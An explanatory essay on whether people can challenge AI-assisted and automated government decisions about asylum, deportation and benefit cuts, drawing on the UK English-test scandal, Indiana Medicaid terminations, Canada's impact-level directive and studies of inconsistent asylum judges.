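# Contestability of AI decisions when errors cannot be undone: asylum, deportation and benefit termination

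## What contestability and irreversible error mean

Contestability is the practical ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and have it corrected. The person needs to know about the decision and the reasons for it, have access to the evidence and enough time, and reach a reviewer with the power to change the outcome. Governments now use AI and much simpler automated systems to help decide who gets asylum, who must leave the country and whose benefits stop. An adverse decision is one that refuses asylum, removes someone from a country, or stops or cuts a benefit. An authority can often carry out an adverse decision long before a tribunal reviews it, so a person may win an appeal and still live with most of the harm.

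### From a voice recording to a corrected record

A British case shows the usual order of events. Between 2011 and 2014, overseas students could support a UK visa application with the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), which the American testing organisation ETS supplied. In February 2014 the BBC programme Panorama filmed people sitting the speaking test for others. ETS then used voice recognition software to look for the same voice on several candidates' recordings, and human listeners checked the matches. According to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *English language tests for overseas students* (2019), ETS classed 33,663 tests as invalid and another 22,476 as questionable, together 97% of all the tests taken in the UK.

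The APPG on TOEIC (2019), a cross-party group of MPs who took up the students' cause, reports that ETS sent its first lists on 24 and 28 March 2014 and that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, then began to act against the people on them. The ministry cancelled the visas of people with invalid results, but the committee found that it sought expert assurance about ETS's methods only two years later. In a Commons debate, an MP explained that notices from this period told students to leave the UK immediately and appeal from their country of origin (Parallel Parliament, *TOEIC Visa Cancellations Debate*, 2018).

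One student, MM, lost his university place in 2014 because of the accusation. The Home Office then cut short his permission to stay because he no longer had a university to sponsor him. MM had to bring two claims for judicial review (a court challenge to the lawfulness of an official act) and send two further legal letters just to get a right of appeal. *Successful TOEIC appellants to be granted 2.5 years Leave to Remain*, published by a barristers' chambers, reports that the tribunal heard his case in 2019 and found the allegation baseless. In response, the Home Office gave him 60 days' permission to stay.

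MM's studies stopped in 2014, and the finding that he had not cheated came five years later. Winning a case did not restore a student's former position because, according to the MPs' group, universities continued to treat cleared students as a risk to their own licences.

Appeals that students could bring only from abroad lacked suspensive effect, the rule that an authority cannot carry out a decision while a challenge to it is pending. In its 2017 judgment in *Ahsan*, the Court of Appeal held that an appeal from abroad would not be an effective remedy for someone accused of cheating who needed to give oral evidence and had no realistic way to do so by video link. The ruling came too late for many people. According to the Public Accounts Committee, by 2019 at least 11,356 of the accused had left voluntarily, and the Home Office had removed, or refused re-entry to, at least 2,859. Nobody knows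 how many of these people were wrongly accused, though some had certainly cheated.

### Contestability, explanation, appeal and oversight

The best-known legal source for contestability is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. It generally prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Where it allows an exception, the person still has the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

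Scholars disagree somewhat about how much the right to contest adds to human intervention. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, Almada (2019) argues that a contestable system must at the very least "allow users and third parties to effectively seek human intervention" (quoted in *Designing for Contestation*, 2021). But Almada recognizes that this may fail, because people may lack the information they need to use the right and the human who intervenes may bring new biases. Almada therefore proposes contestability by design, which means that developers treat the means of challenge as a requirement at every stage of a system's life. In *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, Sarra (2020) argues more firmly against reducing the right to contest to human intervention or to a generic objection to the result.

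American law has no general right to contest AI decisions. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, observe that US proposals concentrate on governing systems in advance and as a whole. They argue for an individual right as well, modelled on due process, the constitutional guarantee of notice and a fair hearing. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a more practical test: whether the affected person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, list speed among the limits on contestability, citing trading bots and autonomous weapons as systems too fast for anyone to challenge in real time. Deportation is slower than a trade, but it raises the same difficulty if it happens before a tribunal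 can rule, so promptness belongs in the test.

People often confuse contestability with explanation. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It is useful for recourse, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time, but it gives her no grounds for saying that the bank was wrong this time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, argue that common explanation methods can at most reveal that a model makes mistakes somewhere among cases similar to hers. To overturn the decision itself, she needs stronger evidence, and they identify three kinds: a wrong fact in her file, a further fact that would change the result, or proof that equally good models disagree about her.

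The English-test cases support them. An innocent student can do almost nothing with the explanation "The software matched your voice", even though it is clear. The student needs the recording, with data tying it to a date, a test centre and a candidate. The MPs' group reported that students who did obtain clips found no such data attached.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as providing enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. This definition is a useful account of what an explanation has to achieve, and it separates the individual's challenge from the broader question of whether anyone should use the model. It is too narrow for asylum, deportation and benefits, because a person may have all the right information and still have no reviewer to take it to, or no time to challenge the decision.

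A formal right of appeal does not guarantee contestability either. Of the people who appealed to the First-tier Tribunal over the English tests, 40% won, but the Public Accounts Committee also described accused students who could not afford an appeal or could not get their recordings from ETS. *Designing for Contestation* cites a survey of social media users in which 245 did not appeal against a platform's decision, some because they did not know how and others because they expected no reply. Errors can also be corrected outside the appeal process. Indiana Public Media (2026) reported that in July 2026 Indiana restored public health cover to Thomas, a disabled five-year-old, after his family had repeatedly contacted the state agency and asked state lawmakers for help. However, few families can count on a lawmaker's attention.

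Human oversight also differs from contestability, because it takes place inside the authority and the affected person may never hear of it. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), recommends judging oversight by the human's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. ETS had two people listen to its matches, which was human oversight of a kind, but the students still had no way to challenge what the listeners heard.

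### Two kinds of error

A wrongful adverse decision is one made against someone who was entitled to a favourable one. If a system is used to identify people to refuse, remove or cut off, this error is a false positive in statistical terms. A missed adverse decision is a false negative, in which someone keeps status or payments they were not entitled to.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe the decision formally. Let *y* = 1 if a student really cheated and *y* = 0 if not. The authority cannot observe *y*, so it uses a model that estimates the probability of cheating, *p*(*x*), from recorded facts, *x*. It acts when *p*(*x*) exceeds a chosen threshold, τ. A wrongful adverse decision occurs when *p*(*x*) > τ but *y* = 0, and a missed case of cheating occurs when *p*(*x*) ≤ τ but *y* = 1. Raising the threshold generally produces fewer wrongful decisions and more missed cases.

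Their paper also distinguishes a decision that is wrong about the person from one that is wrong about the file. In an invented example, the authority's threshold for acting is a 0.9 probability of cheating, and exactly 95% of students whose records look a certain way cheated. The authority follows its rule by acting against all of them, although one in twenty is innocent. If a reviewer checks only whether the authority applied the rule to the file, all the innocent students lose. They can win only if the reviewer considers evidence from outside the file, such as a witness or an interview in fluent English.

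Failing to make an adverse decision when one is warranted does real harm, and preventing this is a large part of why governments want fast, automated checks. The cheating on the English test was organised crime, and the MPs' group noted that courts had convicted 25 people of arranging it by April 2019. The National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, had earlier estimated that weak controls let in between 40,000 and 50,000 people in 2009–10 who came as students but intended to work. Its head at the time, Amyas Morse, did not object to vigorous action against cheats, but he said in a National Audit Office statement that the Home Office should have been equally vigorous in protecting those who had not cheated, however few they were.

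The two errors differ in what the authority can do about them later. If it wrongly leaves a visa or a payment in place, it can usually look again, although it may never recover the money. If it wrongly removes someone or cuts off their medical cover, looking again may come too late. An irreversible error is a wrongful adverse decision whose main harm remains after the decision is overturned. (There are degrees of this, since money is easier to give back than health.)

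In the fall of 2008, Omega Young received a letter asking her to recertify for Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. She called her local Indiana office to say she was in hospital with ovarian cancer, but the state cut her off for "failure to cooperate". She could no longer afford her medication or her rent, and she lost her food stamps and her free transport to medical appointments, the author Virginia Eubanks told NPR in *'Automating Inequality'*. Young died on 1 March 2009. She won her appeal the next day, and the state restored all her benefits. It is impossible to tell from this account whether uninterrupted cover would have prolonged her life, but the months she spent without medicine and rent money were themselves a harm that the appeal did not undo.

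Less severe errors can also cause harm that a later correction does not undo. Immigration officials detained Nomi Raja, another student in the English-test affair, for 125 days. He spent £30,000 on legal fees and received a residence permit six years after his detention, The PIE News (2021) reported. In Indiana, Tyree Collins learned at a pharmacy counter that he had lost his Medicaid, and he cancelled two doctor's appointments. News From The States, which reported his case, notes that a gap in cover can delay prescriptions and disrupt home care even when the state later restores the cover. A successful appeal may also leave the cause of the error in place. Tech Policy Press' *automation and the fight for care* explains that when someone wins back home care that an algorithm had cut, the algorithm does not change, and the next person has to appeal against the same fault.

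### What the system does, and what counts as AI

An AI system can play six roles in these decisions: finding people to investigate, matching identities, sorting cases, summarising evidence, recommending an outcome, and deciding. Any of these can determine the outcome, although only the last is a decision in the ordinary sense, and authorities under challenge often say that their tool "does not decide".

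One use of AI is finding people to investigate. Since 2019 the Home Office has used a tool that rates engaged couples green or red according to the risk of a sham marriage. Officials choose what to do about a red couple, but the rating exposes the couple to interviews, home visits or a delay of up to seventy days, as *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) describes. Another use is matching identities, which the voice software did in the English-test case. Once ETS had reported a match, the Home Office accepted it without question and would consider contrary evidence only on appeal.

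Software that only sorts applications can still harm applicants, though it doesn't always. The UK's settlement scheme for EU citizens received more than 7.2 million applications, and software helped by sending the complex ones to more senior staff. Between 2015 and 2020, the Home Office used another tool to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. It defended the tool as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". But Palmiotto writes that applicants of certain nationalities waited longer and were more likely to be refused.

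The danger with summaries is omission. An asylum applicant might mention only once in a sixty-page interview transcript that police detained her brother. If the summary omits that line and the official reads only the summary, the official will decide a weaker claim than the one she made.

A recommendation can in effect become the decision when the person with the final say has little time or reason to depart from it. Indiana's welfare agency had the final say over benefits but relied on recommendations that came through IBM's contractors, according to a complaint that Courthouse News summarised. Colorado automated the decisions themselves. In the mid-2000s, coders put more than 900 incorrect rules into its public benefits system, which refused Medicaid to pregnant women as a result. IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* takes this example from the legal scholar Danielle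 Keats Citron.

An AI system's role in a decision matters legally because the GDPR's right to contest applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Palmiotto objects that most systems in migration and asylum assist an official, so the right does not apply.

Here "AI" covers all the technologies in the documented cases, from large language models, which generate text, to fixed rules and simple database matches. Many engineers would not call a fixed rule AI, but the person who receives the decision letter has much the same problem whichever technology was used. Each case is labelled by technology. The English-test case used voice recognition with human checks. The visa tool was a risk-scoring algorithm whose full details remain unknown. Colorado used a set of coded rules. In Omega Young's case, Indiana used what Justia's *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012) calls an automated system of processing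 claims, together with online forms and call centres, in place of about 1,500 local caseworkers. The Indiana cases from 2026 involve a system that can close a case before anyone reviews the papers, and the news reports do not describe it as AI.

### Who decides and who hears the appeal

Asylum is protection for people who would face persecution in their own country. Non-refoulement is the legal ban on returning a person to a place where they face persecution, torture or similar serious harm, and a wrong refusal of asylum can lead to such a return. In the UK, the Home Office decides asylum claims, and the First-tier Tribunal has traditionally heard the appeals. In Germany, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees decides, and the administrative courts hear challenges. The applicant's own account is often most of the evidence, which makes a hearing in person especially valuable. AI may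 also be used at the appeal stage. According to Palmiotto, the Dutch justice ministry has evaluated text mining for sorting appeals, including those in asylum cases.

Deportation here means any forced removal from a country, although British law uses the word more narrowly. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security brings most contested cases before an immigration judge, who works for the Justice Department, and the Board of Immigration Appeals reviews the judge's order. In the UK, the Home Office makes the decision itself. Some people it decides against can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, but others can only seek judicial review, which tests whether the decision was lawful and does not ordinarily rehear the facts. This is a serious limitation for someone whose whole case is that the facts are wrong.

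Benefit termination means stopping or cutting cash, food, housing or health support. In Indiana, the Family and Social Services Administration decides who is eligible, and administrative law judges hear disputes over Medicaid, food and cash benefits, according to *ADR Mediator Andy Hedinger*, a staff profile from the Indiana Office of Administrative Law Proceedings. Many terminations depend on paperwork. At the time of Young's case, the agency could ask for 20 to 30 documents, reject an application if one was missing, and send a letter saying the person had "failed to cooperate", according to the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation. Its Indiana branch sued over the practice and won in the state's Supreme Court. Someone who received such a letter could ask for a hearing but might not know which document to bring.

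## Judging how far a wrong decision can be undone

How much a successful appeal can restore depends on what the person has lost by then, and a designer can estimate that before any case goes wrong. Canada's federal government already expects its departments to do so. For each automated system, officials fill in a questionnaire that asks whether the effects of the decision are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists these options and requires officials to explain their choice, but it includes no steps for making that choice. The four options can still be used as grades, and five questions help to assign them.

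1. What does the person lose, including anything that depends on the status or payment, such as a home, a job or a relative's visa?
2. How soon does the loss begin, compared with the time a correction takes?
3. Can money replace it?
4. Can the state still reach the person and put things right?
5. Who bears the loss in the meantime, and what do they have to live on?

The worst answer should set the grade, because averaging the answers could let a generous policy on back pay hide the fact that nobody can bring a removed person home. The grade often depends on timing. If a family's food will run out in a week and a hearing takes two months, the authority should grade the decision by the family's likely condition after two months.

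### Applying the questions

The grade for a refused asylum claim depends on what happens to the applicant after the refusal. If she can stay, work and keep her housing while she appeals, a wrong refusal is likely reversible, because the state knows where she is and a tribunal can give her the status she should have had. It becomes harder to reverse as the months pass, because witnesses move away and her husband and children may be waiting abroad in the danger she fled. If the refusal leads straight to her removal, it gets the same grade as the removal.

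Removal to persecution is irreversible. The harm can start on arrival, money cannot undo torture, and the state that made the mistake no longer controls what happens to the person. In March 2025 the US government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador, although an immigration judge had barred his removal there in 2019. Officials admitted the error, and in April the Supreme Court told the government to facilitate his release, but he did not return until almost three months after his deportation. His case had national publicity, which most people in his position never get. Wrongful removal to a safe country is usually one grade less irreversible because the person can come back, although a student, for example, will often have lost their university place.

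The state can normally reach a benefit claimant and pay the arrears, so the grade depends on what happens before the money arrives. A household with savings may get through a missed food payment with little lasting damage. A disabled person whose payment covers a carer may develop pressure sores or enter a nursing home within weeks, and arrears will not reverse either quickly. The grade for the same stopped payment can therefore range from likely reversible to irreversible, depending on the person. An authority that can't tell these people apart in advance should use the grade for the more vulnerable one.

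### Evidence on the harm

Governments rarely track what happens to the people they remove, so most of the evidence comes from outside groups. Human Rights Watch's *Deported to Danger* (2020) identified 138 Salvadorans who had been killed since 2013 after the United States deported them. It found more than 70 others who had suffered sexual violence, torture or other serious harm, or had gone missing. The researchers searched press reports and court files and interviewed relatives and officials. In many cases, they found a clear link between the harm and the reason the person had fled.

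The count shows that some people suffer irreversible harm after removal, but it can't tell us how often this happens to people who were wrongly removed. The United States deported about 111,000 Salvadorans between 2014 and 2018, so there was roughly one known killing for every 800 deportations, though the killings were counted over slightly different years. The true rate is higher, since no official tally exists and the researchers surely missed some killings. But many of those deported had never claimed asylum, and some of those killed might have faced the same violence without having any particular reason to flee. The risk to people with a valid claim is probably much higher than average, but nobody has measured it.

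The research on short losses of income is better, but its findings are mixed. During the 2013 US government shutdown, many federal employees received a paycheck about 40% smaller than usual and got the rest within two weeks. Gelman, Kariv, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) tracked them through bank and card records in *How Individuals Respond to a Liquidity Shock*. Spending fell sharply, but much of the fall came from people delaying mortgage and credit card payments, at little cost. The interruption did them little harm because they had steady jobs, creditors who would wait, and certainty that the money was coming. Someone whose benefit has been stopped for alleged fraud typically has none of these.

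Running short of money for even a week can affect poorer people's health. *Exhaustion of Food Budgets at Month's End and Hospital Admissions for Hypoglycemia* (Seligman, Bolger, Guzman and colleagues, 2014) examined California hospital records from 2000 to 2008. Among people from low-income areas, admissions for dangerously low blood sugar were 27% higher in the last week of the month than in the first, probably because food money runs out. There was no such pattern among people from high-income areas. The researchers inferred income from postcodes and did not observe anyone's food budget, so the link is indirect.

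After California ended Medicaid for a large group of poor adults in 1982, *Termination from Medi-Cal* (Lurie, Ward, Shapiro and colleagues, 1984) compared 186 of them with 109 patients at the same clinic who kept their cover. Six months later, diastolic blood pressure had risen by an average of about 10 points among those with hypertension who had lost cover, an increase large enough to raise their risk of a stroke. A hearing held at that point would have come too late to prevent this harm. The study was small, took place at one clinic and is four decades old.

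### Canada's four impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has applied to federal departments since 2019 and covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that a tool is covered even if it only supports a decision. The directive therefore covers the assisting tools that fall outside the GDPR's right to contest.

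Officials answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. As of May 2026, the total score places a system at one of four impact levels: little to no, moderate, high or very high. The 2023 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making tied each level to reversibility, and a revision drafted in November 2024, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), made the tie more explicit. The table combines the current score ranges with the wording and requirements of the 2024 draft.

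| Level | Score | Likely effects | Final decision | Peer review | Notice to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little to none, easily reversible, brief | System may decide | None | Plain-language notice |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | System may decide | At least one expert | Plain-language notice |
| III | 51–75% | High, difficult to reverse, potentially ongoing | Human | At least one expert | Notice with a link to an explanation of the system |
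| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | Human | At least two experts | Same as Level III |

The draft also requires more senior approval for higher-level systems: an assistant deputy minister can approve Level I or II, the head of the department must approve Level III, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve Level IV. It requires routes of challenge to be "timely, effective, and easy to access" at every level, whereas the 2023 text required only that departments provide whatever routes applied.

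A reply to a parliamentary question, IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), lists seven published assessments of immigration tools by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the immigration department. All seven tools were rated Level II, including one for refugees with private sponsors. The Immigration and Refugee Board, which decides asylum claims made inside Canada, had carried out no assessments by September 2023 and reported buying no AI or automated decision services. The published scores therefore do not show how officials would grade a tool that helped to refuse asylum.

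IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) gives a rule-based tool for work permits a total of 52 points. Officials answered that the stakes were very high, which added 4 points, and that the effects were reversible, which added 1. They called the effects reversible because a refused applicant has 90 days to apply again and can ask the Federal Court for judicial review. The tool's connection to other IT systems added 4 points, and questions about data added 22.

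IRCC has a good defence against the charge of leniency, because the tool can find an applicant eligible but cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and an officer makes every final decision. Most of the automated tools in IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* work this way. For sponsored refugees, software approves only routine sponsors, and IRCC's *Automation to help process privately sponsored refugee applications* explains that officers decide the refugee's part. An error by such a tool usually delays the answer. But the reasoning about reversibility is weak, because a right to reapply means that officials can change the decision, while the person may not recover the lost job. If a department used the same reasoning for a tool that recommended refusals, almost any decision would count as reversible.

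A deeper problem with the scoring is that the 20 questions on impact carry at most 52 of the 169 available points, or 31%. Even a system that got the worst answer on all of them, including irreversibility, would need many points from other areas to reach Level III, where a human must decide. Officials who don't know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation, the tool also deducts 15% from the risk score. A system with 95 risk points would fall from 56% to 48%, and so from Level III to Level II, even if none of the mitigation made a wrong decision easier to undo. Setting a minimum of Level III for any decision graded irreversible would fix this without a new questionnaire.

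### The value of waiting

Irreversibility also affects when an authority should act. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, separately analysed choices such as whether to build on wild land. Land that has been built on can't be fully restored, but a developer who waits can still build later and may learn in the meantime that the land was worth keeping. A planner who looks only at today's expected costs and benefits will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk. Such a planner leaves out the benefit of still being able to act on what one learns later, which economists call quasi-option value.

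In a hypothetical case, an authority has refused a woman's asylum claim and can remove her today or wait six months for her appeal. Similar cases suggest a 10% chance that she is entitled to protection. We assume that a wrongful removal does 100 units of harm, granting permanent status to someone not entitled to it does 20, and the six-month delay does 2.

If the authority had to make a final decision today, it would remove her, because the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 from removal and 0.9 × 20 = 18 from letting her stay permanently. But it can also wait for the appeal, and if the appeal always produces the correct decision, the only loss from waiting is the 2 units of delay. That is 8 less than the expected loss from removing her today. If the authority could easily bring her back, so that the loss from a wrongful removal was only 15, the expected loss from removing her today would be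 1.5, which is less than the loss of 2 from waiting.

Appeals fail to recognise some people who are entitled to protection. Let *p* be the chance that she is entitled to it, *L* the loss from a wrongful removal, *d* the loss from delay and *r* the share of entitled people the appeal recognises. Removing her today has an expected loss of *pL*. Waiting has an expected loss of *d* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, so waiting is better if *rpL* > *d*. With the original figures, the appeal has to recognise more than 20% of entitled people. If the tribunal also mistakenly lets one in ten of the others stay, the expected loss from waiting rises by 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8, and the appeal has to recognise more than 38%. It might not reach that threshold if she has no lawyer, interpreter or access to her file, and then the delay only postpones the harm.

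### Losses on the other side

Governments can fairly object that a value of 2 for *d*, the harm from delay, is too low. The Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Immigration and Refugee Protection Regulations (Asylum System Reform)* (2026) gives rising numbers of refugee claims as the reason to make the system more efficient. Each pending case takes up housing, staff and hearing time that another applicant needs. If long waits also attract people with weak claims, because they can stay in the country for years while they wait, then a policy of waiting increases *d*. Delay also harms genuine refugees, who remain in limbo behind everyone else.

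A state cannot always undo a mistake in someone's favour either. It may have the legal power to withdraw status, but after five years the person may have a job and children at school, and removal then harms people who did nothing wrong. An authority can demand an overpayment back, but a poor household can repay only in small instalments and an organised fraudster may have disappeared. In rare cases, someone the state should have removed goes on to commit serious violence, and the victim's loss is as irreversible as that of a refugee wrongly sent back.

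Suppose an authority wrongly stops a family's food benefit of $200 a month for three months, and in another case wrongly pays the same benefit for three months. Each error amounts to $600. Taxpayers share the loss from the wrong payment, and money replaces it completely. The family that loses its benefit also goes without meals and may fall behind on rent, and repaying the family later would not undo this. In single cases like these, the family's loss is different in kind and deserves more weight. The comparison is harder when many households are involved. If avoiding one wrongful stop means paying 1,000 households that are not entitled, it costs $600,000 that could have bought care for other people in need. And where an official has specific evidence that a person is dangerous, both errors may be irreversible, so waiting is no longer automatically the safer choice.

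The case for waiting applies to irreversible steps and gives little reason to delay favourable decisions, so an authority can avoid much of the harm from delay by approving strong claims quickly while it pauses removals and terminations. Canada has done roughly this with study permit extensions, which took an average of 162 days. According to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025), a new tool approves the eligibility of routine applicants and sends everyone else to an officer. Those sent to an officer may still lose out if they wait longer than before. The 2025 questionnaire now includes a question about people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks.

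## Deciding what part AI may take

Once an authority knows how badly an error could hurt someone, it can decide how much of the work to give to AI. The options range from using no AI, through clerical support and recommendations, to automatic approvals and decisions that involve no official. People disagree about which to choose, partly because their values differ and partly because they differ on how well officials decide without AI.

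### From a ban to full automation

The Home Office uses two asylum tools built on OpenAI's large language model GPT-4o. One searches country policy documents and answers caseworkers' questions, and the other summarises asylum interviews. Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* calls for an immediate ban on both. The main reason, which *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) explains, is that both tools write new text, so either can leave out a fact on which a claim depends. Having an official sign the decision doesn't fix this, because the official may have read only the tool's version, and the Home Office does not require caseworkers to check it against the original.

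Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, does not reject every use of AI. Its *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) accepts that AI may reduce costs but insists that savings never justify weaker legal protection. Alsherif and Deen set conditions for future tools, including consultation with civil society and proper guidance for caseworkers. The coalition behind a guide hosted by Amnesty International (2025) takes a more sweeping position, opposing "techno-solutionist" migration policy, which treats migration as a technical problem.

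A less restrictive position lets AI handle the paperwork but not the substance of a case. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate where the line might fall, although their purpose is to settle which systems face strict EU rules. Clerical tasks include putting documents into fixed folders, finding exact duplicates and translating interviews, but not marking a document as "less useful" or assessing whether a story is plausible.

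Several governments go further and let AI advise, as long as a person decides. Australian and UK officials have taken this position, according to Chatham House's *Meaningful human control*. Guirguis (2026), in *Immigrants vs. Artificial Intelligence*, argues from the asylum seeker's side that humans should make the final or near-final decision, because algorithms can repeat bias and miss cultural nuance. But an official can be responsible for a decision after doing little more than accepting the AI's advice. Booth (2024), in *Home Office AI tool may influence immigration decisions, critics say*, reported on a tool that proposes enforcement action against migrants, including children. The government said that a human remained responsible for each decision, but campaigners feared that officials would rubber-stamp the proposals.

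Canada's immigration department lets software approve people but not refuse them. It began sorting visitor visa applications from China and India this way in 2018. This policy is attractive because the software's direct mistakes are wrong approvals, which an authority can usually revisit.

Automatic approvals can also help the people whose cases remain with officers. Suppose officers spend 10 hours on each of 1,000 claims. If software resolves the main question in 300 strong claims, and officers need only 3 hours for the remaining checks on each, the authority saves 2,100 hours. It could then spend 3 more hours on each of the other 700 claims, if it doesn't cut staff instead.

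Automatic approval has its own risks. An officer may be suspicious of a case because the software did not approve it, so the authority should hide the sorting result from whoever decides the case. Software trained on past approvals may also favour the nationalities that officials favoured. A mistaken approval can also hurt the person who receives it. The European Commission's draft treats systems that only grant benefits as high-risk, partly because the authority may later demand the money back.

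The case for full automation is strongest in benefits, where some rules depend on facts a computer can check, such as a claimant's age. A correctly coded rule immediately gives everyone in the same position the same answer. But rules can be coded incorrectly, as 900 were in Colorado. Canada's directive allows a system to make the final decision at the two lower impact levels, but neither Canada nor the UK proposes to let software refuse asylum on its own.

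### Backlogs and inconsistent officials

Governments' most common reason for using more AI is speed. EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making* includes a Home Office statement that faster decisions would spare asylum seekers from limbo at taxpayers' expense. The Home Office also promised quicker answers for people in need and the removal of those with no right to stay. Genuine refugees do benefit from being granted asylum early. But Open Rights Group's *New report* quotes the MP Pete Wishart's reply that "a quicker wrong decision is not an improvement".

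The stronger argument for AI is that officials are often inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed US asylum decisions at every level of the system, including 133,000 by 884 asylum officers, covering nationals of eleven countries over seven years, and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years. It compared officials in the same office who had each considered many applicants of the same nationality. Because clerks assigned cases at random, large differences between these officials are hard to explain by differences between the applicants.

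In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In one regional asylum office, some officers granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%. The results also varied with the quality of the applicant's lawyer and the judge's gender and earlier career.

These figures show that there were many errors, even though nobody knows which applicants deserved asylum. If the two Miami judges heard equally strong groups of cases and half of the applicants were entitled to protection, the stricter judge must have wrongly refused at least 45% of all applicants, and the more generous one must have wrongly accepted at least 38%. A different share of entitled applicants would divide the errors differently between the judges, but their two error rates would still add up to at least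 83 percentage points.

Later figures suggest that the problem persists. TRAC, a research centre that analyses US government records, reported in *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* (2017) that gaps between judges widened in 12 of 16 courts between 2010 and 2016. In San Francisco, individual judges' refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 91.6% over the six years to September 2024, according to TRAC data in Punjab Outlook's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*. The Star Tribune found that one judge in Minnesota approved 60% of asylum cases while another in the same court approved 11%. In Canada, the law professor Sean Rehaag has also found wide gaps between the people who decide refugee claims.

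Raw ranges like these can exaggerate the judges' role, because some judges hear weaker cases. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* reports that judges refused 93% of Guatemalans whose best language was Kekchi but only 57% of those who spoke Mam. A judge who hears many Kekchi speakers will therefore tend to have a high refusal rate without being unusually strict. The Miami comparison is more convincing because it holds nationality and court constant.

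Replacing inconsistent officials with one system would make decisions more uniform but not necessarily more accurate, since a system that refused everyone would also be uniform. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues decided against quotas and recommended better training and more independent appeals.

AI could support those reforms without deciding anyone's claim. An authority could use it to compare completed decisions and alert supervisors when one official's results differ sharply from those of colleagues with similar cases. This could show the Miami court that its judges were deciding similar cases very differently, though not which judge was right. The European Commission's draft exempts such quality checks from the strict rules if the system does not propose outcomes in live cases.

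### Putting cases to language models

*Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025) tested how language models choose between immigrants. Mao and Zhao asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, to act as a US immigration officer and pick the better candidate for admission from each of 10,000 pairs of invented profiles. The profiles varied in nine ways, including nationality, education, job plans and reason for applying. They took the design from an earlier survey in which people made the same kind of choice, so they could compare the models with humans.

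The models and the humans all gave the most weight to job plans. With everything else equal, fleeing persecution instead of joining relatives raised the chance of selection by about 16 percentage points with GPT-4 and 12 among humans. A past unauthorised entry lowered the chance by about 35 points with GPT-3.5 and 29 among humans, while GPT-4 rejected such people almost every time. The models also showed nationality bias and sometimes disagreed with each other. When Mao and Zhao interviewed both models about the same pair of candidates, GPT-3.5 chose the one with fluent English, and GPT-4 chose the other because she had previously entered the country legally.

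Mao and Zhao take the resemblance to human choices as evidence that language models could work in immigration. For asylum, the same results are a reason for caution. A job offer has no bearing on whether someone faces persecution, and many refugees have no lawful way to travel. An asylum officer who weighed these facts as GPT-4 did would be making a legal mistake. But the researchers asked for the better candidate for admission, not the person with the better asylum claim, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the much stronger models of 2026 would apply refugee law to a complete file.

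### Why agreement with past decisions is not accuracy

A developer can easily check whether a model agrees with thousands of past asylum decisions, but can rarely check whether it is right. If an official grants asylum, nobody learns what would have happened had the applicant been sent back. If the official refuses and the state removes the applicant, governments seldom find out what happened next. Developers therefore treat the official's decision as the correct answer, even when the official was wrong.

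Suppose 500 out of 1,000 applicants would face persecution if returned. Officials refuse 150 of them and protect 50 people who are not at risk, so they are right in 800 cases. A developer builds a model that agrees with the officials 95% of the time, which means it disagrees in 50 cases. The model's accuracy could be anywhere from 75%, if it is wrong in all 50, to 85%, if it is right in all 50. A model that agreed with the officials 100% of the time would repeat all 150 wrongful refusals.

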